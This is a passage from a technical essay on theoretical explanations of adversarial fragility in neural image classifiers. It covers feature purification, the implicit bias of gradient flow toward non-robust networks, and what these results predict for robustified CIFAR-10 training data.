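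They prove that after standard training, many of the neurons have weights of roughly this form:

$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,M_j \;+\; \sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

Θ omits constant factors. The first term is a pure pattern, which the neuron detects robustly. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a small amount of every other pattern.

A rough calculation with d = 10,000 and k = 28, ignoring constants, shows why the traces matter. A natural image contains about 28 patterns, each with a strength of about 0.19, and the network's output is around 1. The traces in any one neuron respond to the image with only about 0.003, because few of the patterns are present and their effects partly cancel.

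An attacker can instead add a little of every pattern, each pointing towards the wrong label. If this change has an ℓ2 length of 0.19, it alters each pattern by only 0.0019, but the traces in each neuron add up to a response of about 0.05. Over the 28 active neurons, the total is about 1.5, enough to reverse the output. If the neurons contained only pure patterns, the same attack would change the output by about 0.05.

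According to the theorem, when d is large and k = d^0.36, standard training reaches almost perfect clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is close to zero for ℓ2 budgets slightly below 1/√k. This remains true with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. Adversarial training that starts from this fragile network then reaches almost perfect robust accuracy at such budgets, even with only a one-step attack. This further training changes the network's weights by a vanishingly small fraction of their total size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification, because adversarial training mostly removes the traces and leaves the learned patterns in place.

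Gradient descent produces the traces. Each step moves a neuron's weights towards directions that correlate with the label, and the sum of all patterns, weighted by w*, is always such a direction. Standard training doesn't remove the traces because natural images hardly activate them. Even a network that starts with pure patterns acquires traces if standard training continues.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a ResNet-34 adversarially, froze its lower layers, reset the others and gave them standard training. Robust accuracy was 0% for every number of frozen layers they tried, so robust lower layers did not make the rest of the network robust. However, they used the original photographs, and the frozen layers may have let some fragile patterns through.

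In their model, standard training is fragile because of both gradient descent and the way the images combine patterns. They point out that for some other data, such as suitable mixtures of normal distributions, standard training already gives the best possible robustness.

They also prove that the choice of learner can make robustness impossible. On their data, no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust to even tiny ℓ∞ changes, however it is trained. The same is true of predictors based on the neural tangent kernel of their two-layer network. This may be a problem for adv-KIP, which optimises images for a predictor of this general type, because better images will not help a predictor that cannot be robust. The theorem covers networks of limited width and this particular kind of data, so it does not directly explain adv-KIP's results on photographs.

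### Why small weights can make a network fragile

Many different networks often fit the same training set, and gradient descent tends to find a particular kind, a tendency called its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that this bias can lead to networks that are not robust.

They study networks with one hidden layer,

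$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\max\{0,\;w_j^{\top}x+b_j\},$$

and train them by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems describe what happens once such a network classifies every training point correctly under the logistic or exponential loss. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down to those of a solution to

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i .$$

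Training looks for the smallest weights that give each training point a score of at least 1. It reaches a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a minimum, but that point may not be the true minimum. The endless growth of the weights also fits the retest in which small networks became extremely confident after hundreds of epochs and PGD stopped working.

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to m training points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. If q is the largest overlap (inner product) between two points, ignoring its sign, the theorem needs m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)). The rarer label must make up at least a fraction c of the points. Two things then hold:

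- A network with at least m hidden neurons exists that classifies every training point correctly and withstands ℓ2 changes of a size proportional to √d.
- For every network that gradient flow can converge to, a single change z, added or subtracted according to the label, reverses the prediction on all the training points. Its direction is Σ yᵢxᵢ, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)).

Their illustration has one training point for each of d directions, with half the points in each class. For d = 10,000, each point has one value of 100 and zeros elsewhere. In a robust network, every neuron has a weight of 0.02 on its own direction and a bias of −1, which acts as a threshold. Each training point activates only the neuron for its direction, and no change to the point shorter than 50 can reverse the network's output.

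Removing the thresholds and halving the weights to 0.01 gives a network that fits the points equally well with smaller parameters, so it does better on the minimisation problem above. But every neuron then responds to even the slightest change in its direction. Adding 0.04 to a positive-class point in each of the negative class's 5,000 directions changes the point by a length of only 2.83. Each of the 5,000 neurons for those directions lowers the output by just 0.0004, but together they take it from 1 to −1.

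Experiments suggest that the result extends beyond the small datasets in the theorem. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single small change reversed the prediction on every point whose score was close to the minimum, which included at least 92% of the points. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

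The theorem covers robustness only on the training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend it to new test points and much larger datasets. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and the points vary around them with a standard deviation σ of at most 1. The number of clusters and their overlap must satisfy

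$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle\mu^{(i)},\mu^{(j)}\rangle| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

With at least k ln²d training points, but not an extremely large number, every network that gradient flow can converge to is accurate on new points. Yet an input change of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)) reverses almost all of the network's predictions, where c is now the smaller class's share of the k clusters. A different network with only k hidden neurons is also accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8. With c fixed, a hundred times as many clusters make the bound on the successful attack ten times smaller, while the robust network's guarantee stays the same.

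Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. If the clusters are tight, both are accurate, but reversing a nearest-neighbour prediction takes a larger change, of order √d. Both use the same training data, so the difference must come from the learning method.

This is hard to reconcile with the broad claim by Ilyas and colleagues that vulnerability does not stem from a specific model class or training method. They base the claim on the robustness that standard training achieved on robustified data, but success there does not show that the training method is harmless on other datasets.

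### What the models predict for robustified images

| Model | Learner | Where the fragile signal lies | Outcome of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak coordinates | linear | in its own coordinates | robust once those coordinates lose their link to the label |
| Images built from sparse patterns | one hidden layer | in traces of the same patterns that carry the robust signal | fragile, even with unlimited data |
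| Nearly perpendicular clusters | one hidden layer | in the cluster directions, which also carry the robust signal | fragile at any width |

If photographs resembled the model with strong and weak coordinates, a large enough robustified dataset would pass on all of the source model's robustness. Both classifiers would score 97% in the example.

The sparse-pattern model leads to almost the opposite prediction. If the source model has a pure, thresholded neuron for every pattern, matching its activations would give the rewritten image the same active patterns as the target, plus leftovers from the starting image that are too weak to activate a neuron. The rewritten data would resemble the original data with extra noise. A model given standard training on it should build up the same traces and be about as fragile as one trained on the original.

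The measured result on CIFAR-10 lies between the two predictions. At ℓ2 0.25, standard training gave far more robustness on the robustified images than on the originals, but much less than the source model had. At larger budgets, the result is closer to the sparse-pattern prediction, and in the January 2026 retest almost no robustness remained at ℓ∞ 8/255. Most of the attacks that succeeded there against the network trained on robustified images also affected other networks trained on the same images. The cluster theorems predict this transfer, because the same change z works on every network that gradient flow can reach.

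These theorems cover standard training on data of a particular form. Editing the data can change that form, so the theorems don't prove that every altered dataset must fail. For example, someone could add a copy of each training point, shifted by z towards the wrong class, and keep its correct label. A network that fitted the copies would classify the original points correctly even if an attacker shifted them by z, although it might have other weaknesses. The copies lie close to the originals, so the theorem would not cover the enlarged dataset. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly propose adding dense mixtures directly to the training data, which they conjecture is close to what Ilyas and colleagues did.

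The networks in the theorems are also much simpler than a ResNet-50. They have a single hidden layer, and the cluster results describe the limit of very long training without augmentation or weight decay. In practice, training stops earlier and usually includes both.

The cluster theorems suggest a test that needs little computation, because the direction Σ yᵢxᵢ depends only on the training set. With two equally common classes, it points from the average image of one class to that of the other. Researchers could compute this direction from the published robustified images of horses and trucks, scale it to the attack budget, and add it to ordinary test photographs. If adding it fooled many independently trained networks far more often than adding a random direction of the same length, the weakness would come at least partly from the way standard training combines the images.
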